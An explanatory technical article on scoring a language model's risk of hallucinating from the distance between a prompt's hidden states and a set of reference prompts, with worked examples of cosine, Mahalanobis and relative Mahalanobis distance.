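# Predicting hallucinations from a prompt's distance to known prompts

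## What it means to predict a hallucination from the prompt alone

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. Some of the resulting responses are fluent but false, which people call hallucinations. Most methods for detecting hallucinations examine the response after the model has written it. A smaller body of research uses only the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, and compares them with the numbers it computes for ordinary prompts. If they are far apart, the method flags the new prompt as likely to produce a hallucination.

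Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, built pairs of questions to test whether anything inside a model differs between them before the first word of the reply appears. In one pair, the first question asks for the next prime number after 29, which is 31. The second asks for the next prime number after the largest prime number, which has no answer because there are infinitely many primes. The wording is nearly the same, and a model can produce a confident sentence in reply to either. Du found that the model's internal state often differs for mathematical questions, but found no reliable difference for questions of fact.

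### Inside the model before it answers

Language models work on tokens, chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, rather than on letters or words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which may enter a model as D/EEP/SEE/K. (That is one reason why counting letters is hard. In ten trials the model DeepSeek-V3 put the number of Ds in the word at 2 or 3.)

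The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors based on the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, so a prompt of *n* tokens in a model of *L* layers yields an *n* × *L* grid of hidden states. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, treat this grid as the data from which any detector that works before generation must choose. Distance methods reduce the grid to a single prompt vector.

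One pass through the layers fills the whole grid and produces the probabilities for the first token of the reply, so everything a prompt-based score needs is available before the model generates anything. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay frozen. Researchers call a method post-hoc when it works on a finished model without changing it.

### What counts as a hallucination

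OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. The paper it accompanied, by Kalai and colleagues, treats them as a special case of error. Misspelling "Greetings" as "Greatings", for example, is an error but not a hallucination. In summarization and translation, the response should follow a source text, so a claim that the source doesn't support counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) call this a closed-domain hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

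Two studies of hallucinations may not count the same errors. Kalai and Vempala note that people often classify mistakes about rule-governed matters, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, as arithmetic or reasoning errors rather than hallucinations. The later paper still counts the wrong number of Ds as a hallucination, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any incorrect response.

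A refusal such as "I don't know" is not a falsehood, and Kalai and colleagues class it as a valid response. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so the two models had about the same knowledge to draw on. But o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. Whether a model hallucinates therefore depends both on whether the question lies beyond its knowledge and on how readily it guesses, which the question does not determine.

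### Unfamiliar prompts

In machine learning, an unfamiliar input is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines the term formally. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the inputs a model was trained on, an input *x* is OOD when *p*(*x*) is below a small threshold ε, and in-distribution otherwise. The paper's example is a cooking recipe given to a model built to summarize news.

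The meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is clear enough for a news summarizer, whose training articles are available, but not for a general-purpose language model. Liu and colleagues point out that the training corpora are often proprietary, too large for computing statistics to be practical, and so varied that a sample can easily mislead. The practical substitute is a reference set, a collection of prompts whose vectors represent what is familiar. "OOD" then means unlike the reference set, which is a much weaker claim than absent from the training data. For example, a recipe lies far from a reference set of arithmetic questions, though the model may have trained on many recipes.

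Watching for such inputs began with classifiers. An image classifier has to pick a class from a fixed list, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list. Liu and colleagues liken this forced choice to a hallucination. One common warning sign was a low probability for the top class. Another, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, was the distance between the input's internal vector and those of the training examples in each class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues applied the distance approach to models that summarize and translate. These tasks have no classes, so the researchers compared each input with the training inputs as a whole. They also expected the danger to be greater than in classification, because each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake spreads,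 and because a text can be bad in vastly more ways than a label can be wrong.

Studies usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

### The argument from distance

The case for predicting hallucinations this way runs roughly as follows.

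1. Training text covers the world unevenly.
2. Where an input is unlike the training text, a model's output is less reliable.
3. Unlikeness of this sort shows up as distance between hidden states.
4. So a prompt whose vector lies far from the reference set is more likely to draw a hallucination.

Hofmann and colleagues describe much of this chain in their introduction, from unfamiliar input to unwarranted confidence to hallucination. But their summarization experiments label the inputs only by the dataset they came from, as is common in this literature. The chain therefore remains an assumption, and any step in it could fail.

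Training text covers facts unevenly. Einstein's birthday appears often, while someone else's may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern: after the first stage of training, a model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should be expected to hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. (The bound subtracts corrections, which are small when the training set is large, each question has many possible wrong answers, and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) But the theorem concerns how rare a fact is, while a distance score measures how unusual a prompt is, and a question about an obscure person's birthday has the same form as one about Einstein's. Frequent appearance in training text doesn't guarantee a correct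 answer either, since models reproduce popular misconceptions. And a model can correctly answer a question governed by a rule, such as which of two numbers is larger, even if the answer never appeared in training.

The claim that unfamiliar prompts get worse answers is often repeated, but its theoretical support is thin. It goes back to a remark by Kalai and Vempala. Their theorem concerns text that a model generates with no prompt, but they note that an out-of-distribution (OOD) prompt can also cause hallucination, and give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which may have no true completion. An appendix adds that OOD prompts can lead to significantly more hallucinations, because if users send only the prompt with the highest hallucination rate, the overall rate will be very high. This shows that some mixtures of prompts are bad for a model, but not that the rate climbs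 as prompts get less like the training text, since the worst prompt need not be an unusual one. The appendix also notes that, conversely, prompts which already contain the relevant facts can make hallucination unnecessary.

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend the theory to prompts, assuming that prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution. They write that one may expect even higher error rates when this assumption fails, but they do not prove it. They list out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts among several additional causes of error, along with computationally hard problems and falsehoods in the training data. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and which some models may get wrong. They suspect that the miscounted Ds are due less to unfamiliarity than to the weakness of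 the model, because models trained to reason step by step count letters correctly.

There is evidence that unfamiliar input can ruin a model's output. Ren and colleagues saw a summarizer trained on BBC articles respond to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". But an unfamiliar prompt doesn't have to cause a hallucination. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori. A question in Māori is about as unfamiliar as a prompt can be, yet the model can simply answer "I don't know". The task is harder for a model that has learned a little Māori, because it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

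Distance is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is. Hidden states encode many things at once, and Du found that the kind of task (mathematics, fact or code) affected the vectors more than whether the question had an answer. Averaging a prompt's hidden states into one vector can erase whatever made the prompt unusual.

Even if every link held as a tendency, the conclusion would not follow, because two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. If distance correlates with unfamiliarity at 0.6, and unfamiliarity with hallucination at 0.6, the correlation between distance and hallucination could be anything from −0.28 to 1. Only an experiment that scores prompts and then checks the model's answers can determine it.

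### Three targets

An impressive AUROC can mean quite different things, depending on which cases the researchers labelled as positive.

Ren and colleagues label each input by its source, without looking at the summary. For the summarizer trained on BBC articles, a CNN article is labeled positive. A score can therefore separate the two sources almost perfectly and still do little to identify bad summaries. Ren and colleagues point out that people may well want summaries of articles from a new publisher.

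Du labels a question by whether it has an answer, which depends on the question and the world and is the same for every model. But models can respond differently to the same unanswerable question. The question about the largest prime was among the farthest from the answerable ones in both Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, two small models from different developers, yet Llama hallucinated an answer and Qwen refused. In both models, the large distance correctly predicted that the question has no answer, but it correctly predicted hallucination only in Llama.

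The remaining target is whether this particular model will go wrong on this particular prompt. Miftakhova and Zaytsev define it as a probability:

$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p_\theta(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is incorrect}]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *a* runs over all possible answers, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a*, and the last factor is 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. The value depends on both the prompt and the model. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a model that generates several answers to the same question may get some right and others wrong. It can be high even when the most probable answer is correct, because most of the probability may be spread over many wrong answers.

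Miftakhova and Zaytsev's quantity is closer to the risk of not getting the right answer than to the probability of hallucination. They accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or closely matches it, so "I don't know" would count as an error.

These targets can differ even for an ordinary question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model hallucinated three different dates, all wrong. The question looks like any other question about a birthday, so a detector of foreign datasets would probably not flag it. It also has an answer, so a perfect detector of unanswerable questions would not flag it either.

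### What a score before generation buys

Decoding is the stage in which a model writes its reply token by token. It is slow and takes a lot of compute because each new token requires another pass through the layers. Some checks on the finished response multiply that compute by generating several replies and looking for disagreement among them. A distance score adds very little compute to the one pass over the prompt that the model has to make anyway.

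A prediction from the prompt alone also comes early enough for the system to choose how to handle the question. Miftakhova and Zaytsev write that it can abstain, fetch documents for the model, or route the question to another model. Du also lists review by a person.

A score computed from the prompt alone cannot reflect anything that happens during generation. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained detectors on labelled examples and found that prompt-only detectors nearly matched response-based ones on some short-answer tests, but fell further behind on questions that need several steps of reasoning. They suggest that more of the uncertainty in longer answers arises during generation.

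Still, hidden states contain some information that helps predict a hallucination before the reply begins. *FactCheckmate* (2024) trained a classifier on examples labelled as hallucinated or not, giving it only the hidden states of the question. It predicted hallucinations with useful accuracy across several model families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its accuracy for Llama2-13b was within 1% of that of a classifier that also had the model's output, perhaps partly because a multiple-choice reply may add little information. A distance score uses no such labels, only a set of prompts that somebody has chosen as ordinary. It could miss the signal that a trained classifier finds, because that signal need not correspond to greater distance from those prompts.

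## Choosing the reference prompts and turning a prompt into a vector

The developer of a distance score first has to decide which prompts count as ordinary. A large model's training data is rarely usable for this, so they have to pick a sample, and that choice determines what a large distance means.

### Four kinds of reference set

| Reference prompts | What a large distance means | What someone has to label |
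|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The prompt is unlike the examples that adapted the model to its task | Nothing |
| Past traffic in one domain | The prompt is unlike what users of this service usually ask | Nothing |
| Prompts known to be answerable | The prompt is unlike these questions, which all have an answer | Whether each reference prompt has an answer |
| Prompts this model answered correctly | The prompt is unlike those the model has got right | Whether each of the model's answers is correct |

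Fine-tuning means training a general model further on a narrower set of examples. Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned their summarizer on BBC articles, which gave them a natural reference set. But a prompt can resemble the fine-tuning data and still require knowledge that was missing from the much larger first stage of training. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a model tends to answer such a prompt with a plausible falsehood, whereas it tends to answer a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data with nonsense. If the reference set consists of fine-tuning prompts, the prompt that draws the plausible falsehood may well count as familiar.

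Kang and colleagues measured familiarity by how well the model answered a query before fine-tuning, when given a few solved examples first. For TriviaQA, a collection of short factual questions, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. For the multiple-choice test MMLU, they took the negative log-likelihood of the correct option, which is higher when the model gives that option less probability. This unfamiliarity score doesn't use hidden states. It can't screen new prompts because it requires the correct answer. But researchers could use it to test whether a distance score tracks familiarity, since both can be computed for questions with known answers.

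Their experiments also show that fine-tuning can change how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA with the true answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", it said "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. The same distance may therefore predict hallucination in one fine-tuned version of a model and refusal in another.

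A company that runs a chatbot for one domain could use its past traffic as the reference set, but that traffic includes questions the model got wrong. If users often ask about a product launched after the model's training ended, those questions will be close to many reference prompts and get low scores.

Du used only answerable questions as reference questions, and suggests using standard queries from the domain for a deployed system. Someone has to check the reference questions, but this approach doesn't require collecting failures. The check doesn't involve the model, so the same questions can be used for any model, and they may include some that a given model gets wrong.

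Prompts that the model has answered correctly fit the purpose most closely. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of them to find versions of a word problem that a model fails after solving others. Each problem comes from a template that fixes the logic and varies the details, such as how long someone takes to peel and sauté a given number of shrimps. For each template, the researchers collected up to 200 versions that the model had solved, and measured how far other versions lay from them. Their main score compares the model's responses, but they also computed one from the prompts alone, which takes less compute. A set of correctly answered prompts takes the most work to label, because the model has to answer every question and someone has to know the right answer. The set also applies to only one model, and an update to that model can make it obsolete.

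All four sets contain only ordinary examples. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026), a filter for unsafe and off-topic prompts, also stores examples of prompts to reject. It works as a small classifier, in which the stored examples nearest to a new prompt vote on whether to accept it. The vote doesn't measure unfamiliarity, because a prompt far from every stored example is still accepted or rejected based on the nearest ones.

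### How many prompts

Reported reference sets range from 10 to 100,000 prompts. Du used 50 answerable questions for mathematics, 30 for code and 10 for facts. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) uses 50 accepted and 50 rejected examples, following the original kNNGuard settings. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 articles for summarization and 100,000 sentence pairs for translation. For each task, they also used an equal number of examples from a broad background set of web text.

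The number of reference prompts needed depends on what the distance formula has to estimate. A few prompts are enough for a rough average. Nearest-neighbour distance requires no estimate, but a sparse reference set leaves gaps where ordinary prompts look isolated. Mahalanobis distance needs far more prompts because it uses a covariance matrix, which records how the reference vectors vary in each direction. A hidden state in Llama 3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate.

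Also, *n* vectors can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions around their mean, so with 200 prompts the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,897 of the 4,096 directions. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis formula requires one. Ren and colleagues did not have this problem with translation, where 100,000 examples covered 512 dimensions. One remedy for a small set is to keep only a few directions. In an analysis of 61 prompts, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reduced 1,536-dimensional hidden states to the 20 directions of greatest variation before fitting a predictor. But the reduction may discard the directions in which bad prompts are unusual.

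In a small set, the reference prompts also look too familiar, because each one helps to define the centroid, the average of the reference vectors, and so lies closer to it than a new prompt of the same kind would. The size of the effect can be measured with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If ten vectors of equal length are all at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 0.32 with their average, while an eleventh vector at right angles to all of them has a cosine of 0 with that average.

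Mondorf and colleagues avoided this bias by leaving the reference problems out of the later analysis. Du measured the answerable questions against a centroid computed from those same questions. Du's significance tests account for the bias because they recompute the centroid each time they shuffle the labels, but the AUROCs are not corrected for it.

### Which layer and which token

To reduce a prompt's grid of hidden states to one vector, the developer has to choose a layer and decide which tokens to use. Researchers have chosen different layers, mostly without strong reasons. Ren and colleagues used the last layer. Du did the same for comparability with earlier work, although in Du's check the gap between answerable and unanswerable mathematics questions was widest at layers 2 to 5. After initial experiments, Mondorf and colleagues chose a layer about two-thirds of the way up, such as layer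 21 of 32, but they were scoring responses.

kNNGuard combines nine evenly spaced layers. It gives more weight to layers in which the accepted and rejected examples lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. A developer who has only ordinary prompts can't do this, because nothing in those prompts reveals which layer will separate the bad ones. Trying every layer on the test questions and reporting the best one is no solution either, since the winner will look better than it would on new questions.

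The low-compute prompt score in *LPDS* averages the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before any layer processes them. This is very fast, but it ignores word order, so "Did Anna pay Ben?" and "Did Ben pay Anna?" get the same vector.

The prompt's vector is usually either the last token's hidden state or an average over all the tokens' states. In most current language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole prompt. An average mixes it with states computed from fragments. Averaging doesn't have this problem in the models Ren and colleagues use, which have a separate encoder where every token's state draws on the entire input. But if one prompt ends in a question mark and another in a name, their last-token vectors will differ for that reason alone.

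A chat template removes that difference by adding fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, so every prompt has the same last token. The reference prompts and the new prompts need the same template and the same system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message). Otherwise the distance will partly measure differences in the text around the question. If the developer averages over all the tokens, a long system prompt also makes all the vectors more alike. Averaging over only the user's tokens avoids this.

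The system prompt can even change what kind of information the vector holds. In kNNGuard it instructs the model to classify the input as on-topic or off-topic, so the last hidden state probably reflects a judgement of the input more than preparation for answering it. Ronchetti applied this design to hallucinations and got AUROCs above 0.99 on short inputs. But each input contained a passage, a question and the answer to check against the passage, so the experiment tested detection in a finished answer. (The stored examples also had to be about as long as the inputs.)

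Miftakhova and Zaytsev keep the states of all the prompt tokens at one layer and train a detector to weight them, which requires labels. Du lists a systematic comparison of layers and token choices for distance scores as future work.

### Anisotropy and centring

Hidden states from unrelated texts often point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) measured it in each layer by averaging the cosines between random pairs of hidden states from a corpus. The average would be near 0 if the vectors pointed in random directions. It was at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models they tried, and every character-based language model showed marked anisotropy in at least one layer. They argue that rare words, an earlier explanation, can't be the only cause. They also discuss Biś and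 colleagues (2021), who had traced anisotropy in language models to all the vectors drifting in a shared direction, and found that subtracting the average vector almost eliminated it.

Subtracting the mean vector, or centring, helps when a large shared component hides the differences between vectors. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look nearly identical. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Centring changes cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, but not Mahalanobis or straight-line distance, because those depend only on differences between vectors.

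*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) disputes that large models have this problem. Plain cosine distance worked so well at spotting foreign datasets that the paper concludes large models' vectors spread evenly, unlike those of the older BERT family. That evidence is indirect, because crowding squeezes all the cosines into a narrow range but can leave their order intact, and a detector's AUROC depends only on the order. A developer can check a particular model by averaging the cosines of a few hundred random pairs at the chosen layer.

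Centring on the mean of a poor sample can also make detection worse. Liu and colleagues needed the mean of the training vectors for a detector that scores responses. They compared an estimate from the training questions of CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, with a substitute derived from the model's weights, the point at which the output layer favours no token over any other. For Llama 3.2-3B that point is zero, so using it meant no centring. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers on CSQA was 0.628 with the sampled mean and 0.661 with the substitute. The sampled mean did worse even though it came from the same benchmark, but this is one model and one test, and the detector scores responses rather than prompts.

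There is a trap in choosing which mean to subtract. Suppose a developer subtracts the mean *r̄* of the reference vectors *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub> themselves. The new centroid is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)=0$$

A zero vector has no direction, so the cosine distance to it is undefined. Rounding can leave a tiny non-zero vector instead, so software may return meaningless distances without reporting an error. kNNGuard subtracts the mean of its stored examples but avoids this problem because it measures distances to individual examples, not to their centroid.

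Du avoids the zero by subtracting the mean of all the prompts in an experiment, including the unanswerable ones. The code experiment has 30 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. If their averages are *a* and *u*, the overall mean is (*a* + *u*)/2, and subtracting it leaves averages of (*a* − *u*)/2 and −(*a* − *u*)/2. The two groups therefore point in exactly opposite directions on average, whatever the questions are. Even a random split of 60 unrelated vectors of equal length into two groups of 30 would put the group used to compute the centroid at an average cosine distance of about 0.87 from it, and the other group at about 1.13. Du reports averages of 0.82 to 0.89 for answerable code questions and 1.17 to 1.23 for unanswerable ones.

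So part of that gap is probably arithmetic. It is hard to say how much, because Du's questions come in matched pairs, and similarity within pairs would shrink the chance effect. The shuffled-label tests again account for this effect, and only one of the three models passed them on code. The method wouldn't work in a live system as it stands, because prompts arrive one at a time, with no batch to average.

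The solution is to centre the vectors by subtracting the mean of a wider set of prompts, fixed in advance and free of test questions. The choice of this set affects what the score measures. After centring, the reference centroid points from the wider set's mean towards the reference set. If the wider set covers many topics and the reference set is arithmetic, that direction will mostly represent the topic of arithmetic, and an impossible arithmetic question may look normal. A wider set closer to the reference set lets the score reflect finer differences, but it also makes the centroid shorter and its direction more dependent on chance.

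### Scaling to unit length

Differences in vector length can distort Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) investigates why this distance detects foreign images very well with some image classifiers and badly with others. The formula assumes that the vectors in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. In thousands of dimensions, such vectors would all have nearly the same length. In the classifiers that did badly, lengths varied much more than that, and images with short vectors had small distances whether they were foreign or not. For instance, plain black images produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the method classed them as familiar.

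To fix this, they divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and do the same to each new vector. They tested this on 44 classifiers and five foreign datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The share of foreign images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average. Scaling helped 41 of the 44 models, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved lengths. It also improved relative Mahalanobis distance in 39 models, but by less.

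Müller and Hein tested no language models, so scaling prompt vectors is a reasonable guess, not an established improvement. A vector's length might carry useful information about the prompt, or it might mostly reflect how many tokens were averaged, since averaging many different vectors tends to produce a shorter one. Developers can easily repeat Müller and Hein's diagnosis on held-out ordinary prompts. If distance rises steadily with vector length among those prompts, length is probably distorting the score.

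Müller and Hein scale the raw vectors to unit length, whereas kNNGuard subtracts the mean and divides each dimension by its standard deviation before scaling. The two methods give different vectors, so the developer has to choose one and use it consistently.

### The procedure

1. Decide what a flag should mean and choose reference prompts to match. Hold some back for testing.
2. Choose a wider set of prompts for centring, and keep all test prompts out of it.
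3. Fix the system prompt, the chat template, the layer and the token rule (the last token, or an average over the user's tokens).
4. Run the model once over every prompt in both sets, without generating a reply, and store one vector *h* for each.
5. Average the vectors of the wider set to get *m*.
6. Subtract *m* from each reference vector. To scale as well, divide by the length that remains:

$$v=\frac{h-m}{\lVert h-m\rVert}$$

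7. Store whatever the distance formula needs: the centroid, the mean and covariance, or all the reference vectors.
8. For each new prompt, compute *v* with the same settings and the stored *m*, and pass it to the distance formula.
9. If the model, the system prompt or the template changes, start again from step 4. If the reference set consists of prompts that the old model answered correctly, start again from step 1.

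## Computing the distance

A distance formula takes a new prompt vector *v* and the reference vectors *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub>, and returns a single number. Which of two prompts looks less familiar can depend on the formula. Suppose that vectors had only two dimensions and that the reference set consisted of six prompts:

(2, 0), (−2, 0), (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5)

Two new prompts have the vectors A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 1.5). The reference vectors vary a lot horizontally and very little vertically. A lies between two of them, while B is three times as far from the horizontal axis as any of them. But the mean of the reference vectors is (0, 0), so the straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the mean is 3 for A and 1.5 for B, which makes A the more unusual prompt by this measure.

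### Cosine distance to a centroid

If *c* is the centroid of the reference vectors, the cosine distance is

$$d_{\cos}(v)=1-\frac{v\cdot c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The distance runs from 0, when *v* points the same way as the centroid, to 2, when it points the opposite way. The formula assumes that familiar prompts point in roughly one direction and that a vector's length carries no useful information. It needs only an average, so it can work with very few reference prompts.

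The cosine distance from each of the six prompts above to their centroid is undefined because the centroid is the zero vector. Subtracting the mean of a wider set of prompts solves this, but the distances then depend on where that mean is. If the mean is (−10, 0), subtracting it moves the centroid to (10, 0), A to (13, 0) and B to (10, 1.5), so A gets a distance of 0 and B gets 0.011. If the mean is (0, −10), the centroid moves to (0, 10), A to (3, 10) and B to (0, 11.5). A then gets 0.042 and B gets 0, which reverses the ranking even though the prompts and the reference vectors haven't moved relative to one another.

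The reversal happens because cosine distance doesn't change when a vector moves directly towards or away from the origin. In the first case, a prompt at (1000, 0) would also get a distance of 0. The formula also doesn't account for how much the reference vectors vary, so a sideways step counts the same whether ordinary prompts often differ in that direction or never do.

### Mahalanobis distance

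Mahalanobis distance measures each step away from the mean relative to how much the reference vectors vary in that direction. With mean *μ*, the covariance matrix and the squared distance are

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\mu)(r_i-\mu)^{T},\qquad D^2(v)=(v-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu)$$

In the example, the horizontal variance is (4 + 4 + 16 + 16)/6 = 20/3 and the vertical variance is (0.25 + 0.25)/6 = 1/12. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the formula simply divides each squared coordinate by its variance:

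$$D^2(A)=\frac{3^2}{20/3}=1.35,\qquad D^2(B)=\frac{1.5^2}{1/12}=27$$

A is about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean and B is about 5.2, so B is now much farther away. When coordinates are correlated, the formula first rotates the axes to align with the directions in which the reference vectors vary independently, then does the same division.

The average *D*² of the reference prompts equals the number of dimensions, provided that the matrix has an inverse, which gives a baseline for judging other scores. Here the six reference prompts score 0.6, 0.6, 2.4, 2.4, 3 and 3, which average 2. A scores lower than a typical reference prompt, while B scores nine times as high as the most extreme one. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, the average would be 4,096.

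The formula assumes that the reference vectors form a single Gaussian cloud, shaped like an ellipsoid and densest at the mean. Ren and colleagues point out that *D*²/2 equals the negative log of the Gaussian density, apart from a constant, so ranking prompts by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian. Lee and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each class of image, while Ren and colleagues fitted one to all the training inputs.

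The main weakness is that the scaling gives enormous weight to directions with very little variance, even those unrelated to the quality of the answer. If every reference prompt ended in a full stop, for instance, a prompt without one could score very high.

### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

If the reference set contained only the four prompts on the horizontal axis, their covariance matrix would have variances of 10 and 0, and the formula would divide B's 2.25 by zero.

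The same thing happens with longer vectors whenever the set has no more prompts than dimensions. At least one direction *w* then has zero variance, so Σ*w* = 0. Since Σ also takes the zero vector to 0, an inverse would have to turn 0 back into both *w* and 0, which is impossible. Hofmann and colleagues ran into this with a summarizer whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and left relative Mahalanobis distance out of every comparison with fewer than 1,024 background examples. As with a zero centroid, rounding can hide the problem and produce huge, meaningless distances.

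Even when an inverse exists, the estimate can be poor. Suppose prompt vectors were Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in every direction. With twice as many prompts as dimensions, the estimated variances would range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by the small ones inflates the distances of new prompts, so an ordinary new prompt would score about twice as high on average as the prompts used for the fit. With 10,000 prompts in 1,024 dimensions, roughly what Ren and colleagues had for summarization, the range narrows to between 0.46 and 1.74.

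There are three common remedies. One is to add a small constant λ to every entry on the diagonal of the matrix, so that no direction has zero variance. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\bar\sigma^2 I$$

Here *σ̄*² is the average variance across dimensions, *I* is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. The remaining option is to project the vectors onto the few directions with the most variance and compute the distance there. For the four prompts on the axis, the remedies give these squared distances:

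| Remedy | Variances used | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, λ = 0.1 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 0.89 | 22.5 |
| Constant, λ = 10 | 20 and 10 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 9.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.5 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Projection onto the horizontal axis | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |

A small λ or α keeps B ranked as stranger than A, but a large value of either makes the score behave like Euclidean distance, and A ranks as stranger again. For any α below 1, some λ gives the same ranking, because the two matrices then differ only by an overall factor. Shrinkage is easier to set because α doesn't depend on the scale of the vectors, and standard formulas can compute it from the data. But those formulas minimise the expected error in the covariance matrix, so the α they give may not be the one that best separates bad prompts from the rest.

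Projection gives B a distance of 0 because B is unusual only in the direction that the projection discards. Some software replaces the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which has the same effect because it ignores every direction with zero variance. A developer who projects can keep the length of the discarded part as a second score, which is 1.5 for B and 0 for A and all four reference prompts.

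Held-out ordinary prompts provide a simple check on any remedy. If they score far higher than the prompts used for the fit, the covariance estimate is still too noisy.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A prompt can be far from the reference mean in a way that has little to do with the reference set in particular. It might just be very long. Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to cancel such effects by subtracting the distance to a broad background set:

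$$\mathrm{RMD}(v)=D^2_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)-D^2_{\mathrm{bg}}(v)$$

Suppose the background set has the same mean as the six reference prompts and a variance of 20/3 both horizontally and vertically. A's distance to the background is 1.35, the same as its distance to the reference set, so its relative score is 0. B's distance to the background is 2.25/(20/3) ≈ 0.34, so its relative score is about 26.7, which means that B is unusual for this reference set but ordinary for text in general.

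A third prompt, C = (12, 0), has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 21.6, not much lower than B's. It is just as far from the background, so the subtraction gives it a relative score of 0, the same as A's. That is an improvement if horizontal position mostly reflects length, but if C is gibberish, the subtraction removes a useful warning. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore typically fails on prompts that are unlike both the reference set and everything else.

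Ren and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that an input belongs to the training domain and a positive one as a sign that it doesn't. They also show that the score is closely related to a classifier. If reference and background inputs are equally common and both are Gaussian, then

$$\log\frac{p(\mathrm{bg}\mid v)}{p(\mathrm{ref}\mid v)}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}(v)+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{|\Sigma_{\mathrm{bg}}|}$$

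where the vertical bars denote determinants. The last term is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking or the AUROC, but it does mean that zero isn't a neutral point. In the example the term is about −2.2. A's score of 0 therefore corresponds to odds of about nine to one that A belongs to the reference set, and the odds are even only at a score of about 4.4.

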